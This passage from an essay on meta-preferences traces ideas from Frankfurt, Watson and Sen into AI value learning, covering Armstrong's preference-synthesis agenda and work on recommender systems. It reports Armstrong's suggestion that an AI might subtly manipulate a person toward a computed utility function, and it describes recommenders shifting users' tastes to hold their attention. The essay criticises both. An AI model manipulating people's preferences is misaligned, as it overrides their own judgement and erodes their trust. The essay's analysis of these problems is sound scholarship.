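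The tyrant could also condition these higher-order attitudes, teaching people to be proud that they do not want to travel. They would then resemble the willing addict, because they would want to act on the desires they do act on. An advertiser might do the same on a smaller scale, and so might an AI system that can influence the people whose preferences it is learning.

Frankfurt's 1971 essay contains a partial answer. He says that a person feels a lack of free will when he realises that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The tyrant produces the match between his subjects' desires and their volitions, but they may never realise it. The Pomona notes point out that upbringing can also produce such a match. Since everyone's second-order desires come partly from their upbringing, Frankfurt would have to explain how the tyrant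 differs from an ordinary parent. Wholeheartedness does not help, because thoroughly conditioned people have no doubts.

Watson's theory has the same difficulty. He defends the definition of freedom that Berlin attacked, provided that what people most want is understood as what they most value. But he also says that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep. If the tyrant had replaced all of his subjects' values, they would have no standpoint from which to object.

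A moral metaranking could still put the conditioned ordering near the bottom, but if the tyrant had also changed his subjects' morality, somebody else would have to make that judgement. An outsider who did not want to impose their own morality would have to ask how the subjects came to hold their attitudes, including whether they had heard the case for travelling and whether they could have rejected what the tyrant taught them. The subjects' desires, preferences and metarankings could all be the same whatever these answers were.

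## Meta-preferences in AI value learning

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs a way to find out what they value. Researchers call this value learning, and it can draw on behaviour, speech or any other relevant evidence. Chatbot developers do a version of it when they ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises this practice for using preferences in place of values. It traces the practice to three assumptions, which Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identified in 2024: preferences represent values adequately, being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and fitting AI models to data about preferences makes them safe. Sen argued against versions of the first two in the 1970s.

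### Why behaviour is not enough

A viewer who watches videos until two in the morning and is tired at work the next day may care more about the videos than about sleep, or she may care more about sleep and find it hard to stop. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes that people do what is best for their goals apart from random slips. After a few weeks of such nights, a system that assumed this would conclude that she prefers the videos, because random slips would not happen every night.

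Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn without that assumption. Stuart Armstrong was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They described a person using three things:

- The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it.
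- The planner, p, is the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all the person's biases.

A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann supposed that the system already knows π perfectly, so that watching for longer cannot help. Even then, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces π anyway. The viewer's behaviour fits all four of these accounts:

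| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every action scores 0 | She does what she does, whatever the scores |
| Whatever she does scores 1, and anything else 0 | She picks the highest score |
| Whatever she does scores −1, and anything else 0 | She picks the lowest score |
| Sleep more than videos, among many other things | She aims for the best option but struggles to stop |

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can reproduce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three accounts consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth has to describe the viewer's biases in detail. Armstrong and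 Mindermann argue that it is probably longer, though they do not prove this.

Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does, and it needs hardly any extra code. A system that picked (−p, −R) would work against everything the viewer wants.

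Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people dismiss such accounts at once by relying on shared assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like. A system also needs some of these normative assumptions, and it cannot learn them from observation alone. Sen's conclusion was milder, since he thought that choices could at least reveal the ordering a person acts on.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person decides. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, which only four tens would beat, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but someone who knew whether she had been thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence could tell which goal she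 had.

### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

Armstrong developed this suggestion in a research agenda in 2019. He wanted to turn one person's preferences at one time into a utility function that an AI system could safely pursue. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this route would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

The process starts with partial preferences, which are limited comparisons in a person's mental model of a situation. Someone who thinks "I wish I was rich" compares being rich with being poor and holds everything else fixed. Armstrong chose to count such comparisons as preferences, and acknowledged that this was a normative assumption. To find them, the system would have to work out what the person's concepts refer to in the world. It could also ask short hypothetical questions, but long ones might create new preferences.

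The system then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Next, it puts the preferences on a common scale (normalisation) and weights them by how strongly the person holds them. Preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations get less weight.

Meta-preferences raise or lower these weights, and the system adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the viewer's desire for late-night videos has weight 6 and her desire for sleep has weight 5. On these weights alone, the system would favor videos. But she also wishes she cared less about them, and this meta-preference cuts their weight by 30%, to 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, so the system favors sleep. If her wish were weaker and cut the weight by only 10%, to 5.4, the system would still favor videos. Armstrong wanted this to be possible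 because he did not think a vague wish to be different should override a strong desire.

Adding also allows compromises. Suppose one short video before bed would give the viewer 60% of what she wants from videos and 80% of what she wants from sleep. It would score 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.52, which beats both a night of videos and an early night without any. In Armstrong's own example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

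Meta-preferences can also conflict. Someone may want a simple moral system and also want to preserve all the complexity of what they care about. Armstrong would combine meta-preferences by weight too, then apply the result to ordinary preferences. Each meta-preference would be allowed to refer only to preferences below it in a fixed order. Without that rule, the wish for a simple moral system, which is itself simple, could keep increasing its own weight.

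Other meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more. Armstrong would combine such wishes by the standard method, then use the result to change how the system combines all the preferences below them. He would accept "simple preferences should get extra weight", which is about the method, but not "the final utility function should be simple", which is about the outcome. He had no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves. The most troublesome was people's tendency to reject any values computed for them just because a machine had done it.

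### Why the plan needs weights

Rankings alone would not have been enough for Armstrong's purpose. Steedman and Krause's impossibility result, which applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to the different sides of one person, shows why. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always produce an ordering and also meet their four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
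- If one option is better on every aspect, it is better overall.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each aspect ranks those two.
- No single aspect always decides.

Suppose the viewer can watch a video, go for a run or go to bed.

| Aspect | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | video | run | bed |
| Health | run | bed | video |
| Ease | bed | video | run |

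The video beats the run on two aspects, the run beats bed on two, and bed beats the video on two. Ranking the options by the majority of aspects therefore produces a cycle.

A weighted sum avoids the circle because it gives each option a total, and totals can always be ranked. The theorem does not apply because a weighted sum does not meet the third condition. Its result depends on how much better one option is than another, which the separate rankings do not show.

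The drawback is that somebody has to decide how to compare the strengths of different desires. If another scale gave the viewer's desire for videos a weight of 8 instead of 6, the 30% cut would leave 5.6, and the desire for videos would outweigh the desire for sleep. Armstrong suggested choosing the scale by a general principle or by the person's own judgements about trade-offs. He hoped such details would not matter much, but they determine the outcome in a close case like this one.

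### Objections to the agenda

A commenter on the agenda doubted that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to every situation. The commenter valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. He thought the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer to, though it is no easier to solve there.

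Another commenter argued that people have no "actual preferences" against which to check the result, because preferences exist only within some model of the person. Armstrong largely accepted this, and said it was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. On this view, people could test a synthesis only by asking whether its consequences seemed acceptable, and Armstrong proposed checks of that kind.

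Armstrong also wrote that if the utility function seemed safe, people might want the AI to subtly manipulate a person towards it. When a commenter asked why, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent and that people would probably reject a machine's account of them. The commenter suggested letting people change the result, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Letting people change the result seems the better policy, because a person's objection to having values imposed on them is itself a meta-preference.

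The agenda is now of historical interest. Armstrong followed it with a toy model of preference learning. By 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman had co-founded Aligned AI, a company that worked on the narrower problem of how an AI system should extend the concepts it has learned to situations unlike its training data.

### Meta-preferences and manipulation

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), including Armstrong and Gorman, propose a science of preference change. They discuss the common view that serving people's interests means satisfying their idealised preferences, the ones they would have with full information, calm reflection and enough time. They reply that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and they might not want a calmer version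 of themselves to decide.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to be following the person's own standards. A philosopher could still defend calm reflection as the right standard whether or not the person accepts it, but would then have to justify imposing it. Franklin and colleagues add that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. The viewer might be glad to lose interest in videos after reading about sleep, but not after receiving subliminal messages. The paper does not test these ideas.

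Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, have an incentive to change users' tastes when they are rewarded for holding users' attention, because predictable users are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past interactions to predict such changes. They proposed penalising recommenders for pushing preferences beyond "safe" shifts, such as those that would happen without the recommender's interference. In simulations, their model effectively estimated users' preferences and how they would respond to new recommenders.

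Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that users may welcome some of the changes a recommender causes in their preferences. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. They distinguish guilty pleasures, which people enjoy but wish they did not, from "righteous" pleasures, which people are glad to enjoy. Behaviour may look the same in both cases, so they suggest that a recommender should show users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that matches what they want. It could also ask for consent before showing something likely to change their tastes.

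Ashton and Franklin do not test this proposal, and they admit it has a weakness. A recommender could first change users' meta-preferences, much as Berlin's tyrant could, and then change their preferences with their approval.

### Reasons and limits

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that meta-preferences are not enough. A designer who uses them to filter out distorted preferences still needs some idea of what makes a preference authentic or good for the person, which the preferences themselves do not provide. The paper proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which also record people's reasons. Such a model might show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because they want to be there for their children.

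The paper is mainly a proposal, but it describes an earlier study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would attend to in deciding, to find the values behind their slogans. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is evidence that people accept the method, but it does not show that an AI system using the results would behave better.

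Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gave meta-preferences another job. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, but may follow only policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system creates among the person's wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person regrets the outcome when looking back at the end.
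- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system changes the person's preferences, compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to worsen the factual errors behind the person's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Suppose a video app moves a viewer's preferences 1, 2 and 3 points from the baseline in three successive weeks. The total is 6, so a bounded-influence limit of 5 would rule out the app's policy even if she enjoyed every video. The limit matters because reflective endorsement relies on her preferences at the end of the period, so an app that had made her love the videos could pass that test.

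Kanwal and Tran chose these constraints themselves, and the viewer may not share them. If she wanted the app to break her habit quickly, the limit on fast change could hinder that. Kanwal and Tran say that their list is only one possibility and that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention is inadequate in cases such as addiction. They give a mathematical sketch but report no experiments.

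### Who drew on Sen

The citations show more influence from Frankfurt than from Sen. Franklin and colleagues cite Frankfurt for the point that people can endorse or reject their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin take their definition of meta-preferences from Franklin and colleagues' paper, as do Kanwal and Tran, who also cite Frankfurt directly. None of these three papers cites Sen.

Edelman and colleagues cite Sen, including *Rational Fools*, for the case against revealed preference and for social ways of making decisions. For meta-preferences they instead cite Ashton and Franklin, Silva-Leander, and Benjamin Marrow. Silva-Leander was building on Sen's metarankings, so the paper by Edelman and colleagues is indirectly linked to them, although it finds meta-preferences insufficient.

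Armstrong's agenda does not mention Sen or Frankfurt, and his paper with Mindermann does not cite either of them. He may have known their ideas, but these works give no evidence that he drew on them. None of the works on meta-preferences mentions Jeffrey.

### How Sen and Armstrong differ

In Sen's terms, the viewer ranks videos above sleep, but her metaranking places the reverse ordering higher. The metaranking does not weaken her desire for videos or settle what an AI system should do for her. Armstrong's method reduces the weight of that desire and gives a single answer. It also distinguishes a viewer whose wish to change cuts the weight by 30% from one whose wish cuts it by 10%, although both have the same metaranking.

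Sen ranks whole orderings and can use a moral standard that the person does not share. Armstrong works with fragments of preferences and gives moral standards only as much weight as the person does. He accepted that a selfish or bigoted person would therefore get a selfish or bigoted utility function.

Merging the fragments also hides how the person arrived at the result. A viewer who wishes she cared less about videos and one who never liked them much can both end up with weights of 4.2 and 5. Their utility functions would be identical, even though only the first is struggling to change.
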